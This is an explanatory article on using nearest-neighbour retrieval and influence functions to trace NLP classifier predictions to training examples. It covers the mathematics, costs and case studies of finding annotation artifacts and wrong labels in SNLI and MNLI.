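# Using influential training examples to find artifacts and wrong labels in NLP benchmarks

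## Artifacts, wrong labels and the idea of tracing a prediction to its training data

Influential training examples are the items in a dataset that did most to shape a particular prediction of a model trained on it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) retrieve these examples to explain the model's prediction and to check the dataset for faults. A dataset may contain cues that let a model get the answer without understanding the text, and some of its labels may be wrong. Both faults are hard to find by reading because the datasets contain hundreds of thousands of items. With retrieval, the reader can start from one prediction and look only at the handful of training examples that most influenced it.

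### Benchmarks and where their labels come from

An NLP benchmark is a collection of texts, each with an agreed right answer, and a rule for scoring. Its makers usually split it into three parts. A model learns from the training part, and its developers use the validation (or development) part to choose settings and compare versions. The published score comes from the test part, which the model does not see during training. In a classification benchmark, the right answer is a label from a short fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

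Early experiments on influential examples for text mostly used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and fine-tuning continues its training on the benchmark. The model predicts a label for each training item, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the given label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. If a single word predicts the label, relying on that word lowers the loss, even when the word is a bad reason for the label. If the given label is wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

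Much of this literature studies one task, natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first very large dataset for the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), built with about 2,500 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting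 on a couch" (contradiction). Each worker therefore wrote a sentence to fit a label that was already set.

For about 57,000 of the 570,000 pairs, four more workers read the two sentences and chose a label. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, which counts as correct. Every validation and test pair in SNLI went through this check, but more than half a million training pairs have only the label their author was asked to write for.

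*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which was built the same way. It holds 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training set, so a "matched" test set can measure performance on familiar genres and a "mismatched" one on unfamiliar ones. Here too, only validation and test pairs received four extra votes; each of the 392,702 training pairs has one label. In 5.6% of the pairs with five votes, the majority rejected the label chosen by the pair's writer. If the training pairs are of the same quality, roughly 22,000 of them carry a label that a majority of five annotators would have overturned, though some of those would be honest disagreements rather than mistakes.

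### What counts as an artifact

In 2018 three groups found that a program could often guess the label of an NLI item without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that used only which words and word pairs occur in the hypothesis. It reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, where always answering with the most common label gives about 34%, and 52 to 54% on MNLI, where the same strategy gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, came to the same conclusion about SNLI with a different statistical model. Poliak and colleagues acknowledge that some of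 this success could in principle come from ordinary knowledge of the world, since certain statements are unlikely whatever the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no" and "never" go with contradiction, because negating the premise is the quickest way to contradict it. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" go with entailment, and purpose clauses go with neutral. The sample answer in SNLI's instructions to workers contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and Gururangan and colleagues think it probably primed the workers.

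Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, define an artifact using two distributions. The dataset's items come from *D*, while *D\** is the distribution of the ideal task, the one people want a model to learn. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the text *x* has the feature *f* and 0 if it does not, and let *y* be the label. The feature *f* is an artifact if *f*(*x*) correlates with *y* in *D* but not in *D\**.

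Anyone with the dataset can check the first half of that definition by counting, but the second half is harder to check because nobody has a sample from *D\**. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining well-trained experts who label items from the setting where the model will be used, which leaves a good deal to judgement. For example, an "8/10" at the end of a film review does reveal what the reviewer thought, so it counts as an artifact only if we take the task to be inferring sentiment from the prose. A correlation of exactly zero in *D\** is also not always plausible. In any collection of text, a sentence that repeats the words of another may well follow from it somewhat more often than chance. In such cases, "artifact" means a cue that is much more reliable in the dataset than in the task itself.

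Pezeshkpour and colleagues also separate granular artifacts, which are single units such as words, from abstract ones, which are patterns across the whole input. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a granular artifact in SNLI, where every hypothesis with the words "nobody is" has the label contradiction. The standard abstract example is lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. High overlap is associated with entailment. A program can tabulate every word in a dataset against every label, but it can count a pattern only after somebody has thought of it. This is the best reason to hope that influential examples will help, since a person who reads them might notice a pattern that no one had listed.

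*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set for lexical overlap. In the MNLI training data, the paper found 2,158 pairs that support the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, answer entailment", and only 261 that contradict it. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates so that the rule fails half the time. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", although every word of the hypothesis is in the premise. HANS also covers two narrower cues: a hypothesis that is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced"), and one that is a complete grammatical unit of it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept"). Its two labels are entailment and non-entailment. The 2019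 BERT model, fine-tuned on MNLI, got none of the pairs right that only swapped the subject and object.

HANS tests a model's behavior, whereas word counts in MNLI describe only the data, and a model may not use every cue the data contains. In MNLI the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs that contain "never" as for pairs without it, but, as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK*, that figure alone cannot show whether a given model relies on the word. Their system has a language model propose cues as small programs, keeps those that correlate with a label, and rewrites items to remove the cue without changing the right answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls, the classifier was using the cue. Of the ten cues that passed the earlier stages, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a close relative with the same MNLI training, used six, so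 an artifact in a dataset may affect some models trained on it and not others.

Artifacts still matter for larger models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from NLI items and gave what was left to eight large language models. To rule out memorization of the benchmark, they made new items from Wikipedia text less than three months old, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When they instead removed the function words, which include "not" and carry many of the cues, the advantage reversed.

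### Wrong, ambiguous and inconsistent labels

An artifact is a property of the whole dataset. Gururangan and colleagues stress that it doesn't make any single example incorrect. For instance, a sentence about two dogs in a field does entail that there are animals outdoors. A label error, by contrast, affects a single example, which an editor can correct.

People use "label error" for several different things, which Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022) distinguish in *Annotation Error Detection*. A label is incorrect if the item has a unique true label and the dataset gives another. For instance, a well-known collection of news text labels the South African city of Durban as a person. An item is ambiguous if at least two labels are valid in its context. Labels are inconsistent if annotators resolved the same ambiguity differently in similar items. In one article of the same collection, "Wimbledon"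 is labeled as a location in the text and as "miscellaneous" in the headline.

NLI labels are often ambiguous. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are taken to describe the same event; otherwise, the label is neutral. A dataset could adopt either convention, but if it labeled this pair a contradiction and a similar pair neutral, a model trained on both would learn from conflicting labels even though no annotator had misread anything.

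To separate label errors from legitimate disagreement, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 MNLI items for *VariErr NLI* (2024) and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written which. A label counts as an error if no annotator who gave it still stands by their reason. In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5". One annotator had chosen entailment and another contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasons, and only neutral survived. Two other annotators still found the reason for contradiction sensible, so even this procedure can count a label as an error while annotators disagree about it. On average, 1.5 labels per item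 survived, in a sample of items on which earlier annotators had already disagreed.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) note in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* that wrong labels in training data make the model worse, while wrong labels in a test set make comparisons between models less reliable. In samples from four NLP datasets, they found that 6 to 21% of labels were wrong. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42.5% of the items in the validation set of FOLIO, which pairs English sentences with logical formulas.

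### From a prediction back to the training data

Most methods for explaining a classifier mark the words of the input that mattered most. In their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) list influential examples as a separate form of explanation, which identifies the training examples that influenced a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the idea into modern machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which used a technique from robust statistics to trace a prediction through the learning algorithm to the training data. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied influence functions to BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. Rajani,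 Krause and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that needs much less computation in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*. A fine-tuned model turns each text into a list of numbers, its representation, and their method returns the training examples whose representations are closest to that of the input.

Either way the result is a ranked list of training examples with their labels, and a person reads it. Rajani and colleagues drew two inferences from such lists, and the value of the whole approach depends on how well these hold up:

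- If the retrieved examples share nothing with the input except a superficial cue, the dataset probably contains an artifact.
- If the label of a retrieved example clashes with the example's own text, or with the model's prediction, that label may be wrong.

Suppose that a model trained on MNLI reads the pair about the actor and the judge and wrongly answers entailment. The list of influential training examples contains pairs about a railway timetable, a garden and a tax rule, all labelled entailment, and each hypothesis consists of words from its premise. The topics and grammar differ, so word overlap appears to be the common feature. But the list alone cannot show that the model learned an artifact, because it cannot show that these examples drove the prediction or that overlap is the right common feature. Any few sentences share many features, such as length, tense or tone, and a reader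 who expects overlap will notice it quickly.

A conflict between a training example's label and its own text is stronger evidence of a wrong label than a conflict between the label and the prediction being traced. If "A man is asleep on a bench" and "The man is sleeping" are labeled as a contradiction, a reader can see the mistake from the sentences alone, and the influence ranking only helps them find the pair. Influence rankings also include training examples that pushed the model away from its prediction, and these often correctly have a different label.

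Both methods return training examples, so the reader directly inspects training labels, which in SNLI and MNLI were also checked the least. A test label becomes suspect only indirectly, when the test item's neighbours agree on a different label. This can happen for two reasons that call for opposite remedies, and someone has to read the test item to tell them apart. The test label may be wrong, or it may be right and the neighbours may resemble the item only in a cue, as in the actor and judge example, where the neighbours are all labelled entailment but the correct answer is non-entailment.

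## How influential training examples are computed, and what the mathematics guarantees

Nearest-neighbour retrieval and influence functions both rank the training examples of a fine-tuned model, but only influence functions estimate each example's causal effect on the model. For a neural network, they estimate a narrower effect than their formula suggests.

### Nearest neighbours in the model's representation

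BERT places a special classification token in front of every input, which for NLI is the premise followed by the hypothesis. The last layer computes a vector for that token, and Rajani and colleagues use this vector as the representation of the whole input. They also tried averaging the vectors of all the tokens, which worked less well. Their method has five steps:

1. Run every training item through the model once and store its vector and its label.
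2. From each coordinate of the vectors, subtract the mean over the training set and divide by the standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its numbers are large.
3. Compute the vector of the new input and normalise it with the same means and standard deviations.
4. Find the *k* training items with the smallest distance *d* to the input.
5. Give each of them the weight exp(−*d*/*T*), divide by the sum of the *k* weights, and add up the results label by label.

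Rajani and colleagues call *d* an L2 distance, but their formula defines it as the squared L2 distance, the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The temperature *T* sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

Suppose the four nearest items lie at distances 1, 2, 2 and 4, and *T* is 1. Their labels, in the same order, are contradiction, entailment, contradiction and entailment. The raw weights are about 0.368, 0.135, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing by their sum gives 0.56, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.03, so contradiction gets a probability of 0.77, although an unweighted vote would be a tie. With *T* at 10, the four weights are nearly equal and the probability drops to 0.54.

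Someone inspecting a dataset needs only the ranked list, which is the same for every *T*. Rajani and colleagues used the probabilities for prediction, substituting the neighbours' answer for the model's own when the model's highest probability was below a threshold. This would be pointless if the two answers always agreed, so an input's neighbours can favour a different answer from the prediction that a reader wants to explain.

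The labels of the training items affect the distance only through the representation learned during fine-tuning. A model that has memorised a wrong label may therefore have moved that item closer to items of the wrong class.

### Leave-one-out retraining and the influence formula

The most direct way to measure what a training example contributes is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training the model again and measuring how the loss on the input changes. For MNLI this would take 392,702 training runs, one for each training pair. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), separates methods that retrain on various subsets of the data from methods that use gradients, such as influence functions.

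Koh and Liang start from a model whose parameters θ give the lowest possible average loss over *n* training examples. Write *g*(*z*) for the gradient of the loss on an example *z*, which lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how the average gradient changes as the parameters move. The derivation then runs as follows:

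1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Give *z* a small extra weight ε. This adds ε*g*(*z*) to the gradient, and the parameters have to shift by some amount Δ to bring the total back to zero.
3. A small shift Δ changes the average gradient by about *H*Δ. Solving *H*Δ + ε*g*(*z*) = 0 gives Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*).
4. The shift changes the loss on the input *t* by about *g*(*t*) · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of *z* on *t*:

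*I*(*z*, *t*) = −*g*(*t*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)

Deleting *z* amounts to changing its weight by −1/*n*, so we can estimate the resulting change in the loss on *t* as −*I*(*z*, *t*)/*n* without retraining the model.

The factor *g*(*z*) is large for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers and mislabeled examples tend to score high. The factor *g*(*t*) picks out the parameters that matter for the input. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. If *z* moves the parameters in a direction that barely changes the other examples' losses, the resistance is low and *z* has a large effect. To test whether this factor matters, they left *H*⁻¹ out of the calculation for a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image was then scored as helpful, although many were in fact harmful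 because, as inputs to the model, they were very different from the test image.

Koh and Liang define influence so that a positive value means more weight on *z* raises the loss on *t*, which makes *z* harmful. Much later work reverses the sign. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) and *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) both count helpful examples as positive. The second paper calls helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents.

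The sign also depends on the label used in the loss for *t*, which, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, does not have to be the true one. For example, a model wrongly labels the pair about the actor and the judge as entailment. The training pairs that taught the model to rely on word overlap are opponents if the loss uses the correct label, non-entailment, and proponents if it uses the predicted label. With two labels, switching from one to the other reverses the whole ranking, so anyone who reads only the top of the list has to know which label the loss used.

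These guarantees do not apply to nearest neighbours. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, warn that "there is no guarantee that similarity reflects 'influence' at all". For example, the model may fit the training pair closest to the input almost perfectly. The pair's gradient is then close to zero, and so is its estimated influence on any prediction.

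### Self-influence, with an example small enough to check

If *z* and *t* are the same training example, the formula estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if it were missing from the training set. This is the example's self-influence, *g*(*z*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), with the sign chosen so that harder examples get higher positive scores. *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) explains why self-influence might expose bad data. If the loss on an example would rise sharply without that example in the training set, the model could not have learned the answer from the rest of the data and had to memorise it.

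Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for every item. It is trained on four items labeled 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss is half the squared error. Training sets θ to the mean label, 1. The gradient on each item is θ minus the label, which is 1 for each item labeled 0 and −3 for the item labeled 4. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so *H* is 1. The self-influence of the item labeled 4 is therefore 9, compared with 1 for each of the others.

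The formula estimates that removing the odd label will raise the loss on it by 9/4, or 2.25. Retraining on the three zeros gives θ = 0, and the loss on the odd item rises from 4.5 to 8, an increase of 3.5. So the formula finds the right item but underestimates the effect by 36%, because it treats a large change as a small one. If the odd label were one of 100 items instead of four, the estimate would be only 1.5% too low.

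The estimates for the other items are wrong in a different way. The odd label has a harmful influence of +3 on a zero item, and the formula predicts that removing the label lowers the loss on that item by 0.75. That drop is impossible because the loss is only 0.5 and a squared error cannot go below zero.

Influence functions can also underestimate the effect of deleting many examples together. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that the estimated effects of groups correlated strongly with the actual effects but were consistently too small. Its theoretical analysis showed that neither pattern has to hold in general, and the paper left open whether they hold for neural networks.

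High self-influence does not prove that a label is wrong. An unusual value gets the same score whether it is a typing error or rare but correct. Bejan and colleagues list the possible causes of a high score: a wrong label, an ambiguous text, an item from a different source, or an item that is simply difficult for the model.

### Variants of the formula

In the example with four labels, the odd item has the largest influence on every item, including itself. Similarly, in real datasets, a few badly fitted examples with large gradients can rank as the most influential for many unrelated inputs. Several of the variants below address this problem, and others avoid the Hessian. In every row except the last, a higher score means that the training example helps to lower the loss on the input.

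| Method | Score of training example *z* for input *t* |
|---|---|
| Influence function, sign reversed | *g*(*t*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*) |
| Gradient dot product | *g*(*t*) · *g*(*z*) |
| Gradient cosine | *g*(*t*) · *g*(*z*), divided by the lengths of both gradients |
| Relative influence (RIF) | *g*(*t*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), divided by the square roots of the self-influence of *t* and of *z* |
| TracIn | the sum over saved checkpoints of learning rate × *g*(*t*) · *g*(*z*) |
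| Representer points | α(*z*) × *f*(*z*) · *f*(*t*), where *f* is the last-layer representation |

The gradient dot product weights all directions in parameter space equally, however sharply the loss curves along them. If the gradient covers only the last layer of the classifier, the score is the dot product of the two examples' representations multiplied by the dot product of their error vectors, which are the model's probabilities minus the given labels. Nearest-neighbour retrieval by similarity uses only the first factor.

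Barshan and colleagues derived relative influence by asking which change in a training example's weight would most affect a given prediction while altering the model as a whole by no more than a fixed small amount. Geometrically, this replaces a projection with a cosine, so the score depends on the direction in which an example pulls the model's parameters, not on how strongly it pulls. In the example with four labels, all four items then have scores of the same magnitude, because with one parameter a gradient can only point up or down.

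Barshan and colleagues tested the effect on an image classifier by collecting the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence returned only 4,869 different examples, and the model gave their labels a mean probability of 0.511. Relative influence returned 26,430, with a mean of 0.928. The second set is more specific to each input, which should help someone looking for artifacts to spot a shared cue. It may be less useful for finding wrong labels, because normalisation pushes down badly fitted examples, which Barshan and colleagues acknowledge may be what someone debugging a dataset wants to see.

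TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, defines influence through changes in loss during training rather than through deletion. In its ideal form, it credits each training example with the drop in the loss on *t* at every step that used the example. These credits sum exactly to the total drop in that loss over training. Nobody can record these drops for inputs that arrive after training, so the practical version approximates them with gradient dot products at a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Many users keep only the last checkpoint to save computation, and TracIn then becomes the plain gradient dot product multiplied by a constant.

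Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, showed that TracIn omits a term needed to predict the effect of retraining without an example. The formula adds up separate training steps, and their order doesn't affect the sum. But if an example is missing at one step, all later steps start from different parameters. The paper derives the missing term, which carries the effect of earlier steps forward.

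*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced representer points. If training penalises the squared size of the last layer's weights and reaches a point where the gradient is zero, the model's score for each class is exactly a sum of contributions, one from each training example. Each contribution is the dot product of the training and test examples' representations, multiplied by a coefficient α that is large when the model fits the training example badly. With the usual cross-entropy loss, α for the training example's own label is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that label.

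The sum is exact, but it does not predict the effect of deleting an example, since retraining would also change the representations and the other weights. Yeh and colleagues needed an extra round of precise optimisation to reach a zero gradient, and for a model trained without the penalty they fitted a new last layer to imitate the old one. Madsen and colleagues describe the method as numerically more stable than influence functions, but point out that it uses only the last layer's representation. The method's signs refer to a class score rather than a loss, so an example that supports a wrong prediction counts as "excitatory", whereas TracIn with the correct label counts it as an opponent.

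### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation of the influence formula holds under three conditions. The average loss must be strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl with one lowest point; training must have reached that point; and the change in the training example's weight must be small enough for straight-line approximations. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the first condition and can be trained until it meets the second. BERT's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop fine-tuning before the model settles in any of them.

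Without these conditions, the Hessian may have directions of zero or negative curvature. It then has no inverse, or an inverse that turns tiny errors into huge scores. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that *H* becomes *H* + λ*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. In the example with four labels, λ = 1 doubles the curvature and halves the odd label's self-influence from 9 to 4.5. Damping doesn't change the order of the items there, but with many parameters it can, because it shrinks the effect of flat directions much more than that of steep ones. Choosing λ is also difficult, because making every direction's curvature positive requires a λ larger than the size of the most negative curvature. In an image network that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the most negative curvature was about −5, while reasonable values for the regularisation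 were around 0.0001.

Many implementations therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no negative curvature for the usual loss functions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the damped Gauss–Newton version as the practical form of the influence score.

Another departure comes from the size of the Hessian. BERT's base version has 110 million parameters, so the matrix has about 12 million billion entries, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate would take about 12 petabytes to store. Programs therefore approximate the product *H*⁻¹*g* without building the matrix. The LiSSA algorithm does this by repetition. For a single direction with curvature 0.5, it starts at 1, then repeatedly halves the current value and adds 1, which gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards the correct inverse, 2. In a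 nearly flat direction with curvature 0.01, the correct inverse is 100, but after 100 repetitions it has only reached about 64. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as extra damping.

EK-FAC, a more recent method, approximates the curvature of each layer by combining two much smaller matrices, which can be inverted directly, without iteration. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that its error is significantly smaller than LiSSA's for large models. But their error bound omits any error in the directions of curvature, because they assume that EK-FAC finds these exactly and errs only in the amounts.

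### What influence functions estimate instead

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) splits the difference between the influence estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining starts from scratch and may end at a different minimum of the loss, whereas the influence formula describes a move away from the trained model. The second comes from damping, which penalizes moving far from the current parameters. The third arises if training stopped early, because further training changes the model even if no example is removed. The last two are the errors from the linear approximation and the solver.

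In the neural networks they tested, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

average *D*(new prediction, old prediction) − ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ stands for the parameters of the finished model. The average runs over the training set, and *D*, the Bregman divergence, measures how far the new predictions have moved from the old ones. For cross-entropy, minimising this first term is like training on a dataset in which the model's own predicted probabilities have replaced the labels. The second term rewards a higher loss on *z*, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. In words, the PBRF describes how the finished model would change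 if it had to unlearn *z* a little while keeping its other predictions as they are.

For five image networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the results with the influence estimates. The estimates' correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, and with retraining from the finished parameters it ranged from −0.28 to 0.51. Their correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, but the rank correlation, which is what matters for a ranked list, was lower in some networks, down to 0.52. The study's only language model was a two-layer transformer, much smaller than BERT, and stopping its training early contributed most to the mismatch with retraining.

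Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects for a small image network that had not converged. But they retrained it from the finished parameters, which removes the first of the five differences.

Schioppa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by following the parameters over time. They showed that the lack of convexity is less serious than it seems, because near a point where the original loss is flat, the slightly changed loss also has a flat point, which the formula approximates. But retraining may not lead to that point. Two training runs whose losses differ only slightly can drift apart, and Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on this drift that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. The drift did grow exponentially in experiments with BERT on film reviews and with an image network.

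Schioppa and colleagues tested how long the estimates remain useful. Starting from a saved BERT model, they slightly lowered the weight of one training example, continued training, and compared the changes in loss on 16 test items with the influence scores. They did this for 32 training examples and repeated the whole experiment nine times. The correlation between the two was high after a few steps, fell quickly and then hovered around zero. The order of the batches and the random numbers stayed the same, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the decay. They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of reweighting an example over a limited number of further training steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

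The two accounts are compatible because a penalty on distance and a limit on the number of steps both keep the model near its starting point. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) keeps this interpretation for larger models and uses the PBRF as its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

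The change of question matters less for finding wrong labels than for explaining how a model learned something. A wrong label that the model had to memorise should stand out under either question, because the model would easily stop predicting it. But a claim such as "the model learned this shortcut from these examples" is about the whole history of training, so a local estimate around the finished model cannot establish it.

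Even perfect leave-one-out results would not settle that claim. Pruthi and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one will probably change nothing, even though the copies matter together. An artifact presents the same problem with many more examples. More than 2,000 pairs in MNLI support the word-overlap rule, so removing any one of them should hardly weaken it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists missed group effects and sensitivity to the randomness of retraining among the reasons why researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as a standard.

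### What the computation costs

Computing an influence function takes one product with the inverse Hessian for each input and a gradient for every training example. In 2021 Pezeshkpour and colleagues timed this for a BERT classifier of film reviews on a 2015 graphics processor. One test item took about 5 minutes using the parameters of the top five layers, and under 0.01 seconds using only the last linear layer. A similarity search took under 0.0001 seconds. All 1,821 test items would therefore take about six days with five layers, or about 0.2 seconds with similarity search. They did not attempt the whole model because the solver became less stable with every layer they added.

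Computing similarity takes little compute because the model processes each training item only once, without computing gradients, and the stored vectors can be reused for every later input. Rajani and colleagues report that it is about 300 times faster than influence functions for datasets of fewer than 2,000 examples, with a greater speedup for larger ones.

Influence functions now run on much larger models, but they still need more compute as the data grows. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that the compute required by every gradient method rose roughly in proportion to the number of documents. EK-FAC jobs used 820 of the study's 2,426 GPU-hours, although they covered only three methods. To save compute, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of their full training corpus, so their lists could not include influential sentences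 outside the sample.

Retraining still takes far more processor time than computing influence scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used 190 GPU-hours to compute influence scores for its language models. It used about 5,700 hours on a faster type of processor to train the study's 275 models, most of them to check what the scores implied.

Part of the computation only has to be done once. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) stored compressed gradients for about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples and reused them for seven different targets. Each target then added 0.07 GPU-hours, or about four minutes. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small encoder to reproduce a larger model's influence rankings, which makes it 18 times as fast as the quickest comparable substitute. Such an encoder is as fast as a similarity search, but because it is trained on influence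 scores, it can reproduce their errors.

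## Single cases: reading the neighbours of a wrong prediction

An investigation usually starts with an item that the model got wrong. The investigator reads the item's nearest or most influential training examples, suspects a shared cue, and then needs to check that suspicion without relying on the same examples.

For this check, Rajani and colleagues used LIME, a 2016 method that estimates which words of an input mattered to a prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, typically by deleting words, records the model's probabilities for them, and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's weight in the linear model estimates how much that word raised or lowered the predicted probability. LIME does not use the training data, so errors in the retrieval cannot affect its results.

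### Colours and contradiction

Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a small sample of SNLI with 1,666 pairs. In one validation item, a man wearing "a white shirt and an orange shirt" jumps into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. The correct label is entailment, but BERT predicted contradiction. In shortened form, the four nearest training pairs were:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
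|---|---|---|
| Two boxers fight, and the one in purple shorts tries to block a punch | Both boxers wear black pants | contradiction |
| A woman in a purple dress and black boots drinks from a glass bottle | She drinks from a plastic bottle | contradiction |
| A woman in purple shorts and a brown vest has two dogs near her, one of them black | She is walking three dogs | contradiction |
| A young lady in purple and black runs past an orange cone | She is walking calmly | contradiction |

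None of these scenes resembles a man jumping, but all four premises mention colours, as does the premise about the man. Rajani and colleagues inferred that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction. The LIME results supported this inference, since the colour words were among the most important to the prediction in the jumping example.

Someone who saw only the jumping item would probably have suspected the "not" in its hypothesis, since negation is a well-known cue for contradiction in SNLI. None of the four neighbours contains a negation, so the list pointed away from that explanation. Besides colour, the neighbours have two other things in common. They all describe clothing, and each hypothesis gets one detail of the scene wrong, which is an ordinary way to write a contradiction. LIME cannot rule out this last pattern because it weights single words, not a relation between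 two sentences.

### A repair that strengthened another cue

Rajani and colleagues also trained BERT on a counterfactually augmented version of the same sample. Crowdworkers had edited the pairs just enough to change the correct label, which brought the training set to 8,330 pairs. An edited pair keeps most of the original's words but has a different label, so those words should become less useful as cues. The new model labelled the jumping item correctly, and LIME no longer highlighted the colours.

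The model trained on augmented data got another item wrong, however. The hypothesis is that one man is dressed up for a night out "while the other is not", and the correct label is neutral. The first model had predicted neutral, and three of the item's four neighbours had that label. The second model predicted contradiction, and all four of its neighbours had "not" in the hypothesis. Three of them were labelled contradiction, including one in which a girl is dancing in a parade and the hypothesis says she is at home, "not celebrating". In the fourth, people look at things under microscopes and the hypothesis denies it, but the label is entailment, which is almost certainly wrong. The neighbours therefore pointed to both a possible artifact in the word "not" and a possible label error. Rajani and colleagues separately tested whether neighbours can reveal label errors, using planted errors.

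LIME gave "not" the highest weight. Rajani and colleagues also report that "not" occurs about 37% of the time in the original training set and 60% in the augmented one. They found that BERT's accuracy on entailment items with negation dropped by 10% after augmentation. This is probably because adding "not" is one of the smallest edits that turns an entailment into a contradiction.

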